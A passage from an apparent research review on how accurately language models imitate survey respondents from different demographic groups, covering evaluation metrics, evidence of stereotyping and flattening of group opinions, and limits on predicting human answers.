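None of these scores shows which demographic groups the model predicted less accurately. A low F1 for the AfD means the model was poor at identifying people who chose that party. To learn whether it was less accurate for groups such as women or people on low incomes, researchers would need a separate confusion matrix for each group.

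### Measures that rank two groups in opposite orders

Some studies compare the share of people giving each answer without matching predictions to individuals, and their measures can conflict too. For *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), Sun, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer as invented respondents. They drew each respondent's attributes at random, each from its distribution in the group they wanted to imitate, then compared the model's answers with those in the 2020 American National Election Studies. The table shows what percentage of white and Black respondents gave each answer about the state of the economy.

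| Answer | White, survey | White, GPT-3.5 | Black, survey | Black, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 5.8 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Good | 26.5 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Neither good nor bad | 26.3 | 49.0 | 30.7 | 43.4 |
| Bad | 30.0 | 20.1 | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Very bad | 11.5 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 0.2 |

Sun and colleagues report two measures of the difference between the survey and the predictions. The percentages also allow a calculation of subgroup error.

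| Measure (higher is worse) | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 861 | 159 |
| KL divergence | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| Subgroup error, in points | 11.6 | 12.5 |

GPT-3.5 did about five times worse for white respondents than for Black respondents when measured by chi-squared, but almost three times worse for Black respondents when measured by KL divergence. Its subgroup error was about equally high for both groups.

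Chi-squared tests whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Its value depends on the number of people, so doubling both samples doubles it even if every percentage stays the same. About 70% of the survey's 5,441 respondents, or roughly 3,800 people, were white, while the published figures imply that fewer than 500 were Black. If the white group had been as small as the Black group, with the same percentages, its chi-squared would have been about 110, lower than the Black group's 159. A high chi-squared for a large group is strong evidence that there is an error, but it doesn't show that the error is large.

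KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) uses shares instead of numbers of people, so it does not automatically grow with the sample:

KL divergence = sum over answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here, p is an answer's share in the survey, q is its predicted share and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large when a model almost never gives an answer that many people chose. A quarter of Black respondents called the economy "very bad", compared with 0.2% of synthetic Black respondents. That answer alone adds 1.20 to the Black group's score, and the other four answers together lower the total to 1.05. For white respondents, "very bad" adds only 0.36.

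This makes KL divergence good at detecting opinions that a model has nearly erased, but it also lets a few answers change the score a lot. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 472 synthetic Black respondents, only one of whom answered "very bad". If three more had answered "very bad" instead of "bad", the score would have dropped from 1.05 to about 0.70.

When a model never gives an answer that some people chose, KL divergence is infinite. On same-sex marriage, 23% of Black respondents opposed any legal recognition of gay couples, but no synthetic Black respondents did. Sun and colleagues report a score of 1.10, which is only possible if they replaced the zero with a small number. The score then depends on the number they picked.

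Among the 23 groups, average KL divergence across ten questions was highest for Black respondents (0.63) and lowest for white respondents (0.25). Four questions account for about 70% of the total for Black respondents, and on climate change GPT-3.5 predicted their answers more accurately than white respondents' answers. The averages are good evidence that the model was more likely to leave out opinions common among Black respondents, but they don't show that it predicted their answers less accurately on every topic.

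Good results for the whole sample can hide errors within groups. In ten runs by Sun and colleagues, an average of 57.4% of the synthetic respondents voted for Joe Biden in 2020, close to the survey's 58.9%. But when they simulated each party's supporters separately, 99.96% of Democrats voted for Biden and 99.2% of Republicans voted for Donald Trump, which exaggerated the loyalty of both parties' supporters.

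### Matching the answers but not the respondents

A synthetic sample can get the share for every answer right and still combine the answers in ways that no real person does. For example, suppose half of a group wants both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants neither. If half of the synthetic sample wants only higher taxes and the other half wants only more spending, support for each policy is still 50%. Any score that compares the answers one question at a time would be perfect, even though no synthetic respondent has the same pair of views as anyone in the real group.

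Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six recent models for this kind of error. They used two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies, and represented each person by their answers to 100 questions. They matched each real respondent to the synthetic respondent with the most similar answers and measured how much the two sets of answers differed.

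The respondent coverage gap focuses on people whom the synthetic sample represents badly. It is the distance within which 95% of real respondents have a synthetic neighbour, divided by the distance within which 95% have a real neighbour. A score of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the real respondents as well as another sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the synthetic respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
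|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, after correcting their answer shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Answers drawn at random from the survey's shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer at random, independently of the person's other answers. The random method has an advantage because it uses the real answer shares for each demographic group. But even after correction, when the models matched those shares at least as closely as the statistical methods did, they still covered the real respondents less well than the statistical method that links pairs of answers.

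Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models mostly generated typical respondents and left out unusual ones. In the election survey, the other three models generated some respondents unlike any real one. Larger samples helped only slowly, and three models still scored above 1 with 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 did slightly better than random draws on the election survey, but no better than the statistical model that links pairs of answers.

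Kumagae and Kaneko average their main results over hundreds of demographic groups, so the averages do not show whether the people left out mostly belong to minorities or are people in every group who hold unusual combinations of opinions.

### What a study should report

A confusion matrix for each group is the most useful thing a study can publish. Readers can use it to calculate accuracy, precision, recall, every version of F1 and subgroup error, then choose the measure that suits their purpose. A question with five options takes 25 numbers per group, which fits in an appendix. Studies that predict only answer shares can't produce a confusion matrix, but they can publish the shares and the number of people they are based on. Studies that use synthetic respondents across many questions also need to check whole sets of answers, because a separate matrix for each question can't reveal impossible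 combinations.

Group sizes matter for the same reason they matter with chi-squared. The number of people who gave each answer matters too. Even in the worked example's group of 800, only 30 people answered B.

A score also needs a simple baseline for comparison, and random guessing is usually too easy to beat. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compares its models with random guessing that picks every option equally often. In the larger group above, random guessing would score 50%, while always guessing A would score 96.25%. A model with 90% accuracy would look excellent compared with random guessing, even though it would do worse than always guessing A.

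A better baseline looks up the most common answer among people with similar demographics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), this lookup correctly predicted 58.9% of answers to the General Social Survey, and none of the four language models tested beat it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup.

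Every score for a group should have a confidence interval that reflects the number of people it is based on. In the worked example, the 95% margin of error for accuracy is about 1.4 points in the larger group and about 7 points in the smaller group. The smaller group's 1-point advantage over guessing the most common answer could easily be due to chance. Recall for B in the larger group is 2 out of 30, or 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 21%.

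Running the model several times does not provide this interval. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) shows error bars for each subgroup's accuracy, but they measure only how much the results varied across three runs with the same people. If a group had 30 members and the model gave nearly identical answers each time, the error bars would be tiny even though a different 30 people might produce a very different score.

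*When Synthetic Users Fail* uses a better method, the paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the survey's respondents and recalculates the difference in accuracy between the model and the demographic lookup for the same people. The best model on the General Social Survey was 0.1 points less accurate than the lookup, with an interval from 2.8 points worse to 2.2 points better.

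## The case that the gaps come from bias in the models

Suppose 60% of a group support a policy and nothing in their profiles shows which ones. A model that predicts support for a random 60% of them will be wrong about many individuals but right about the group. If a model instead puts support at 80%, the difficulty of predicting individuals doesn't explain the overestimate.

Models' errors often go in one direction, which depends on the label in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini overestimated disapproval of Trump by 15 points among Black respondents but by only 5 in the whole sample. All six models in the climate study underestimated women's concern relative to men's. If women were merely hard to predict, that would not explain why all six models erred in the same direction. In *Necessary for What?*, a simple statistical method avoids the models' errors using the same facts about the same people,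 which is even stronger evidence of bias.

A weakness of this argument is that a model's errors can lean in one direction even if it has learned nothing false about the group. If 60% of the group is in support, a model that always gives each person's most likely answer would put support at 100%, because of how it handles uncertainty. Errors of this kind could partly explain several of the findings below.

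### How a model could learn a distorted picture of a group

If few people over 75 post about housing policy, a model's training data contains few examples of their opinions on it. When the model is prompted to answer as an 80-year-old, it has to rely on patterns from everyone else, so its answers drift towards the opinions of people who write more. This would make groups look too similar and reduce accuracy mainly for the groups that write least.

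Even a group that writes a lot may leave little text that a model can connect to it. Text on the internet seldom states its author's demographics, as Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* A retired Catholic electrician who complains online about bus fares probably won't mention being retired, Catholic or an electrician. When the word "Catholic" appears next to an opinion, the writer is often a journalist, a critic or someone arguing about religion. A model may therefore learn how other people describe Catholics, or how the most outspoken Catholics write. This would tend to exaggerate differences, since people mostly mention a group's opinions when those opinions are distinctive.

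After a model learns from this text, its developers train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful and appropriate. This training can shift the opinions the model expresses by default, and some of the shift may persist when a prompt asks for someone else's opinion. For example, a model that has learned to avoid harsh statements about immigrants might soften the answers of a persona who would make them. The errors would be largest for groups whose opinions are furthest from the default.

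Models also favour typical answers, which can make a group look unanimous. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) describe a related pattern in *Plausible but Not Valid*, a study of synthetic answers about work. They suggest that a model given a detailed persona may settle on one general trait, such as "hardworking", and answer all related questions to match it. They based this hypothesis on reading the models' answers and have not tested it.

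Some of these mechanisms would shrink the differences between groups, and others would enlarge them. A study that finds models understate these differences therefore doesn't refute one that attributes errors to stereotypes, and both findings could reflect bias.

### Default opinions and generic personas

Early evidence of bias came from models' default answers to opinion questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to questions from Pew's American Trends Panel with those of American demographic groups. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, it found that GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans and matched moderate Democrats most closely. Shor and colleagues add that the models matched the views of older people, Mormons and widowed people especially poorly.

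Those models are now several generations old, and a model that sounds like a moderate Democrat by default might still imitate a Mormon widow well when given her persona. However, Shor and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Qu and Wang, which found that models predicted the opinions of educated, upper-class, liberal white men more accurately than those of other Americans. This could be because a model's default opinions affect its answers even when it is given a persona. It could also be because educated liberals give more consistent answers than other people, which would make them easier to predict.

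In *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) apply the criticism to personas. They argue that models misrepresent groups and make the members of each group look too much alike (within-group narrowing). According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, Wang and colleagues think that single-attribute prompts produce only a handful of generic personas. Pew Research Center similarly concludes from the research so far, including its own, that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

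Narrowing can create an accuracy gap even if a model treats every group the same way. Suppose 95% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, and the model predicts unanimous support in both. Its estimate is 5 points off for the first group and 40 points off for the second. Both errors arise because the model understates disagreement, but the second is larger because the second group is more divided.

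### Party stereotypes

Shor and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that models rely on stereotypes of political parties. In a draft from January 2026, they had about 30 models play participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and answer 30 policy questions on abortion, guns, health care, immigration, the environment and trade. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each personal characteristic was linked to the participants' real answers and to the models' answers. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

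The researchers also used each set of answers to place people on a single scale from liberal to conservative. In 26 of 27 models, synthetic Democrats and Republicans were further apart than real ones, and in the median model they were about three times as far apart. GPT-5 mini did better but still put the parties about twice as far apart as the real ones.

Every model in the study had a larger error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 and 20. This consistency is weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models may all have learned the same stereotype.

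For smaller groups, Shor and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows its average error over the 30 questions and how often it correctly predicted which side had the majority.

| Group | People | Average error, in points | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
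| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for white Republicans. But it predicted the majority opinion of Black Republicans correctly on only 15 of the 30 questions, no better than chance. Some of those misses may not mean much, because the margin of sampling error for 121 people is about 9 points, so the survey may not reliably show which side had the majority.

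The large error for Republicans is also not clear evidence of false stereotypes. If Republicans split 70 to 30 on a question and a model gives all of them the majority answer, its error is 30 points. An average error of 29.5 points is therefore about what we would expect from a model that usually picks the majority Republican answer and gives it to nearly every Republican. The error for Democrats could be smaller because they agreed with each other more on these 30 questions.

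Another test by Shor and colleagues suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not turn people's characteristics into opinions consistently. The researchers described the same 200 people 100 times, changing only the order in which the prompt listed their characteristics. Predicted support varied by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question, and by at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. For example, predicted support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Most runs were closer together, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points. The researchers don't break these results down by group, so the instability could affect all groups equally.

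### Changing one attribute at a time

A more controlled way to look for stereotypes is to change one fact about a persona and see how the answers differ. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this with 37 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They started with a spring 2020 survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about organisational change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave the models the profiles of 100 of these employees, then changed the person's gender, education or managerial role and asked the same questions again.

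The table compares the average shift in the models' answers with the difference between the real groups. Both are in standard deviations of the real answers, so 0.5 means half the typical spread in employees' answers.

| Attribute changed | Average shift in models' answers | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
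| Woman or man | 0.06 | None detectable |

These results count against a general claim that models caricature groups. For role and education, the models' answers moved in the right direction more than 99% of the time, and on average by roughly the right amount. For gender, the models added a tiny difference that the survey doesn't support.

The models differed widely, though, with the average shift for role ranging from 0.18 in one model to 0.98 in another. The education comparison is also shaky because only 15 of the real employees had stopped at secondary school.

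The match for role may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Real managers differ from other employees in more than job title. They may be older or have been at the company longer, and those differences contribute to the 0.46. The researchers changed only a persona's role, so an accurate model might have shifted its answers by less than 0.46. A shift of 0.49 could therefore exaggerate the effect of being a manager.

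The audit didn't test race or party, so it provides little evidence about the groups with the most worrying results elsewhere. People argue online about Republicans far more than about Lithuanian middle managers, so a model could have learned a caricature of Republicans even if it learned a reasonable picture of managers.

### Answers that follow the label

The strongest evidence for bias is in *Necessary for What?*, which tests how models use demographic labels when they are also given other information about the individual. The models answered as participants in two American surveys, a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality (1,000 people and 63 questions) and a 2023 survey about national identity (1,513 people and 27 questions). Each prompt contained eight of the person's other answers and 15 demographic facts, including race, religion and income but not party.

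The researchers then paired each person's own answers with the demographic details of someone chosen at random, and ran eleven models on both surveys. The models' answers mostly followed the borrowed details. If the models had relied mainly on the individual's own answers, their output would still have shown differences between people's real groups. In the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups when the researchers sorted people by the borrowed details, but only 12% when they sorted them by their real group.

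This is clearest for income. People in households earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people in households earning $30,000 to $50,000. The gap between these two groups in the models' answers was 51 points when the answers were sorted by the borrowed income label and 2 points when they were sorted by real income.

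Income helps predict who owns stocks, so relying on a label isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore gave the same information to a logistic regression trained on other participants' answers. Its predictions also followed the borrowed labels, but they relied more on the individual's own answers.

With everyone's correct demographic facts restored, the median model reproduced 76% of the Pew survey's differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of its differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. The next table breaks down the attitude results by attribute, combined across all eleven models.

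| Attribute | Models reproduce the difference | Models reverse the difference | Regression reproduces the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 46% | 2% | 86% |
| Income | 42% | 9% | 83% |
| Education | 28% | 9% | 75% |
| Marital status | 27% | 5% | 80% |
| Age | 23% | 13% | 82% |
| Religious attendance | 20% | 6% | 80% |
| Religious affiliation | 18% | 9% | 77% |

The regression's results barely vary between attributes, but the models' results vary a lot. If differences by age or religion were harder to predict from these profiles, the regression should have done worse on them too. The models failed to use information that was in the prompt.

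The models did better on race than on any other attribute here, but they still missed about half of the differences. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to reject reducing economic inequality as a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models predicted a gap of 5 points or less, while the regression predicted 17.

The reversed differences are harder to explain without bias. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted the opposite. In the national identity survey, six models reversed a difference between people of Mexican and English origin on whether American ancestry is important for being truly American. The regression reversed no differences in either survey. Uncertainty alone would make a model's predictions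 for different groups too similar, but it wouldn't make seven models put the groups in the wrong order. The models probably learned a false association from their training text.

### Why some tests find flattening and others exaggeration

The median model in *Necessary for What?* predicted differences between groups that were only about a fifth of their real size. But Pew found that its digital twins tended to exaggerate such differences, even though they represented members of the same panel that supplied one of the two surveys. If models can be biased in either direction, almost any error could count as evidence of bias, so it matters whether something explains why the two results differ.

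Whether models flatten or exaggerate differences between groups depends partly on the topic. The same models that flattened differences in attitudes slightly exaggerated the difference in stock ownership, and Ratto also found that the direction varied by topic. But topic can't be the only explanation, because Shor and colleagues found that models exaggerated differences between the parties on attitude questions too.

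Party labels could also contribute. *Necessary for What?* left party out of its prompts, while Shor and colleagues included it. A party label could exaggerate differences between races. Most Black Americans who support a party are Democrats, so a model that makes all Democrats sound alike will make Black respondents as a whole sound too Democratic. This might be part of why GPT-4o-mini, whose personas included party, overestimated Black disapproval of Trump. But party labels don't always lead to exaggeration. When Morris and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an estimated party for each synthetic respondent, its predictions for Democrats and Republicans were too similar.

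The amount of information about each person probably isn't the explanation. *Necessary for What?* also tested seven of its models without giving them any of the person's earlier answers. These models reproduced 40% of the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 42% when they had eight answers. Pew's twins also had earlier answers, but they erred in the other direction.

The most promising explanation is the way researchers turn a model's output into an answer. *Necessary for What?* averages the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, whereas Pew takes one answer per synthetic respondent. Suppose a model gives every member of group A a 55% chance of supporting a policy and every member of group B a 45% chance:

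| | Group A | Group B | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Average of the model's probabilities | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| Share whose likeliest answer is support | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The same model shrinks the difference with one method and more than triples it with the other. *Necessary for What?* itself suggests that taking one answer per person could turn a common attitude into a nearly unanimous one. This explanation also fits the result of Morris and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.4 for probabilities and found that its predictions put the parties too close together.

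Taking the most likely answer can either exaggerate differences between groups or erase them. If real support were 65% in one group and 55% in the other, a model that estimated both figures correctly would predict 100% support in both, erasing the difference. This method should exaggerate differences when the groups' majorities disagree, as Democrats and Republicans often do, and erase them when the majorities agree. That fits the results from Pew's twins, which exaggerated differences between groups and also made some answers look nearly universal.

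A direct test would score one model's predictions for the same people and questions both ways. Until someone does that, the explanation is plausible but unproven. It also can't explain the reversed differences between Catholics and atheists, since a model that correctly ranks two groups by probability won't reverse them when it gives each person's likeliest answer.

### How much of the accuracy gap comes from bias

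The main objection to the bias explanation is that errors that lean in one direction show that a model is biased, but not that bias causes the whole accuracy gap. If a model overestimates support for a policy by 10 points in every group, it is biased, but its error is the same for every group. Bias creates a gap only if it affects some groups more than others.

Flattening, in which a model understates the differences between groups, can make its predictions less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose 10% of a small group and 30% of a large one hold an opinion, and a model predicts 28% for both. It is off by 18 points for the small group and 2 for the large one. When a model's answers resemble the majority's, flattening mostly reduces accuracy for people whose opinions differ from the majority's. But *Necessary for What?* mainly measures the differences between groups, and a predicted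 difference that is 20 points too small could come from errors in the predictions for either group or both.

The reply is most convincing for individual accuracy, which a model can raise by predicting a group's majority opinion too often. Suppose 70% of a group support a policy and a model can't tell which members do. If it predicts support for a random 80% of them instead of 70%, its estimate of the group's support is 10 points too high, but its individual accuracy rises from 58% to 62%. Low individual accuracy for a group therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is biased about that group.

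Removing the bias might not improve individual accuracy much either, because demographics add little once a predictor has a person's answers to other questions. In the Pew survey, adding 15 correct demographic facts to a person's eight earlier answers reduced the median model's error on individual answers by only 3%. The regression improved even less, although it used the same facts much better when comparing groups.

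The reply is much weaker for subgroup error. In a large group, individual quirks average out, so a big error in the predicted share has to come from the model or the test. Unpredictable people can contribute to it only if the model gives the most likely answer too often, as GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done with Republicans. That error would come partly from the model and partly from real disagreement among Republicans. It wouldn't be model bias in the strict sense, because it would disappear if each person's answer were perfectly predictable.

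The median model missed or reversed 58% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey, while the regression failed on only 18%. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the models' failures were avoidable with the same information about each person. That probably overstates the role of bias, because the regression had learned from other people's answers to the same questions and the models had not. Some of the models' failures may come from a lack of information about what a group thinks on an unusual question. Better models may have more of this information. In each of the five model families tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences. But even the best models reproduced only about 60%, and four of the five larger models still reversed more differences when given the person's demographic facts than without them.

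## The case that some groups' opinions are harder to predict

Even an unbiased language model would predict some groups' opinions less accurately if those opinions were less closely related to the information it had about each person. Suppose two groups are each half liberal and half conservative, and each is evenly split over a new tax. In the first group, 90% of liberals support the tax and 90% of conservatives oppose it. In the second, both figures are only 60%. A model that has learned these patterns but is given only each person's ideology does best by predicting that every liberal supports the tax and every conservative opposes it. Its predictions will be right for about 90% of the first group and 60% of the second.

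That best possible score is the group's predictability ceiling. To calculate it, sort people into profiles, so that everyone about whom the model has the same information is together, and give everyone in a profile its most common answer:

predictability ceiling = sum over profiles of (share of the group with that profile × share of those people who give its most common answer)

The ceiling on accuracy depends on the information used to make the prediction as well as on the people. For example, adding church attendance might raise the second group's ceiling to 80% and leave the first group's at 90%. Calling a group "hard to predict" therefore means little without saying what information was used.

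### Opinions that don't hang together

Most predictions of opinion rely on people's views being connected. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this connection "constraint" and defined it as how well we can predict someone's other attitudes from one of them. For example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive taxes.

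Converse, a political scientist, compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the public. Both groups answered similar questions about employment, schools, housing, foreign aid and other issues. The table gives the average strength of the link between answers to two questions, where 0 means no link and 1 is the strongest possible.

| Opinions compared | Candidates | Public |
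|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic issue and a foreign one | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on employment predicted their opinions on federal housing well (0.59), but voters' opinions on employment predicted almost nothing about their opinions on housing (0.08). Some opinions were related in the opposite direction from what a commentator would expect. For example, people who wanted more government welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes.

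Converse judged from a second set of questions that about 17% of the public had a broad understanding of the distinction between "liberal" and "conservative", while 37% were vague about it. The people who understood the terms best and used such ideas most readily averaged nearly seven more years of schooling than those at the other extreme. If less educated people organise their opinions less along ideological lines, a model that works from party and ideology will predict them less well. But this argument combines two separate findings, and the table compares politicians with everyone else, which is a far bigger contrast than graduates with non-graduates.

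Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions instead. He estimated how much inconsistency vague questions and answer options would produce, and concluded that they accounted for nearly all of it in the main earlier study. If he was right, better questions would raise the limit on how accurately answers can be predicted. But for a model that has to predict answers to the existing questions, the limit is the same whatever causes the inconsistency.

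### Answers that change on a second asking

People often contradict themselves even when nothing has happened to change their minds. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked online respondents the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random.

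Jenke and King doubt that missing opinions or bad questions explain most of this instability. When they improved the wording of four election survey questions, the changes in instability were too small to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and for the country, then had them vote for four offices on that basis. About 45% split their votes between the two candidates. Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is part of how people decide. Most of their surveys involved choices between invented candidates or policies, so people may be steadier on questions they have thought about for years, such as abortion.

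This randomness limits individual accuracy. If a person says yes with probability p each time, then:

chance of a changed answer = 2 × p × (1 − p)

best possible accuracy = the larger of p and 1 − p

Someone who says yes 80% of the time will repeat their previous answer only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes for them will be right 80% of the time. The highest accuracy a model can reach is therefore usually above the share of people who repeat their answers. When 23% of people change their answers, a model with exact information about each person's tendencies could reach 87% accuracy if everyone were equally likely to change, but only 77% if 46% of people answered at random and the rest never changed.

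The ceiling on a model's accuracy would be lower for groups whose members changed their answers more often when asked again. If everyone within a group were equally likely to change their answer, the ceiling would be about 92% for a group in which 15% do and 82% for one in which 30% do, a 10-point gap that no model could close.

There is some evidence that groups differ in this way. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) reports that older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Research on political sophistication is more mixed. Some studies find that well-informed people's opinions are more stable, though often only slightly, and others find little difference.

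People may also change their answers because they have changed their minds, especially if the interviews are far apart. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) takes some of its human reliability figures from General Social Survey interviews two years apart, and treats them as lower bounds for this reason. But Zaller and Feldman (1992) cite surveys that interviewed the same people three or five times, which strongly suggest that almost all of the instability in answers is random.

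Models tend to make more mistakes on questions that people answer inconsistently. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's consistency and a model's accuracy across 68 questions. Ambiguous wording could cause both the inconsistency and the mistakes. The result makes it plausible that inconsistent groups are also harder to predict, but it isn't a comparison of groups.

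### What a party label reveals

Party is one of the most useful facts in a persona, but it helps much less in predicting the votes of Independents than those of partisans. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite an example from Argyle and colleagues' study of GPT-3. The tetrachoric correlation between predicted and real votes, a measure of how closely two yes-or-no outcomes go together, was between 0.90 and 0.94 for voters as a whole but about 0.02 for Independents in 2020. GPT-3's predictions for Independents therefore had almost no relationship to how they voted. The high overall figure came mostly from partisans, whose votes can usually be predicted from their party alone.

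This shows that GPT-3 couldn't predict Independents' votes from a short backstory, but it doesn't prove that they vote unpredictably. GPT-3's training text was older than the 2020 campaign, and "Independent" covers very different people. Among the most politically sophisticated Americans in Converse's data, independents outnumbered strong partisans, but the least sophisticated people were the most independent. A prompt that contains only the word "Independent" doesn't indicate which kind of person it describes.

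For Black Americans, party may be uninformative for nearly the opposite reason. In the survey that Shor and colleagues used, 93% of Black partisans were Democrats. Knowing someone's party provides one bit, the standard unit of information, when a group is evenly split, but at most about 0.35 bits when the split is 93–7. Party therefore can't show much about which Black respondents disagree with each other. This matters only if they do disagree, and the calculation doesn't measure how much they do.

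### A test without personas

All of this evidence is indirect, because a persona study can't easily show whether predictions are poor because people are unpredictable or because the model misreads the persona. Kim and Lee's study of the General Social Survey avoids this problem because it doesn't use personas. They used the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, and reduced each answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

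The language model in Kim and Lee's system, Alpaca-7B, reads only the question and was kept unchanged during training on the survey. The system represents each respondent with 50 numbers fitted to that person's own answers. Those answers include party and ideology, but Kim and Lee left out race, education and income after finding that they made little difference. Because the system never reads a description such as "a Black woman on a low income", it can't apply a stereotype that such a description might trigger.

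To test the system, Kim and Lee hid a tenth of the answers, trained it on the rest and had it predict the hidden ones. They repeated this until the system had predicted every answer. Their main score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the system assigns a higher probability of agreement to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

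They also ran matrix factorization, a method that uses no text. It learns a set of numbers for each person and each question from the pattern of answers alone, then combines the two sets to predict the missing answers. Any gap that appears in both methods is unlikely to come from what Alpaca-7B learned from the internet.

| Group | People | AUC with the language model | AUC without text |
|---|---|---|---|
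| White | 54,395 | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| Black | 9,413 | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| Other race | 3,864 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Less than high school | 13,629 | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| High school | 34,365 | 0.865 | 0.853 |
| Graduate degree | 5,367 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Lowest-income fifth | 13,750 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Highest-income fifth | 9,509 | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Independent | 10,510 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| Strong Democrat | 11,067 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
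| Strong Republican | 6,759 | 0.876 | 0.863 |

The gaps are almost identical with and without the language model. The gap between white and Black respondents is 0.018 with the model and 0.017 without it, and the gap between the top and bottom education groups is 0.035 with it and 0.037 without it. Kim and Lee conclude that the gaps probably reflect how tightly different groups' beliefs are organised.

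They also tried a harder task, in which they hid all of one year's answers to a question. They give two overall scores for this task, 0.862 and 0.829, and the results for groups fit the lower one. The gaps by race, education and income appeared again with both methods. The gap by party was less robust. With the language model, predictions scored 0.825 for Independents and 0.833 for strong Democrats, but without text they scored 0.730 and 0.729.

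All of these gaps are small. Out of 100 pairs of answers from each group, the system would rank about 87 correctly for white respondents and 85 for Black respondents. Independents are only slightly harder to predict than strong partisans, whereas GPT-3's correlation for Independents was near zero. Votes are not the same as opinions on thousands of other questions, but much of GPT-3's inaccuracy for Independents was probably due to having so little information about them.

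The results also show that ideology isn't the only thing that makes people predictable. A question's link to ideology explained only about 5% of the variation in how well the system predicted answers to it. The system did well on many questions about prayer and traditional gender roles that had little to do with being liberal or conservative, but poorly on some highly ideological ones, such as trust in the news media. A group could therefore have loosely organised political opinions and still be predictable on other subjects.

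### Does the system just fit the majority best?

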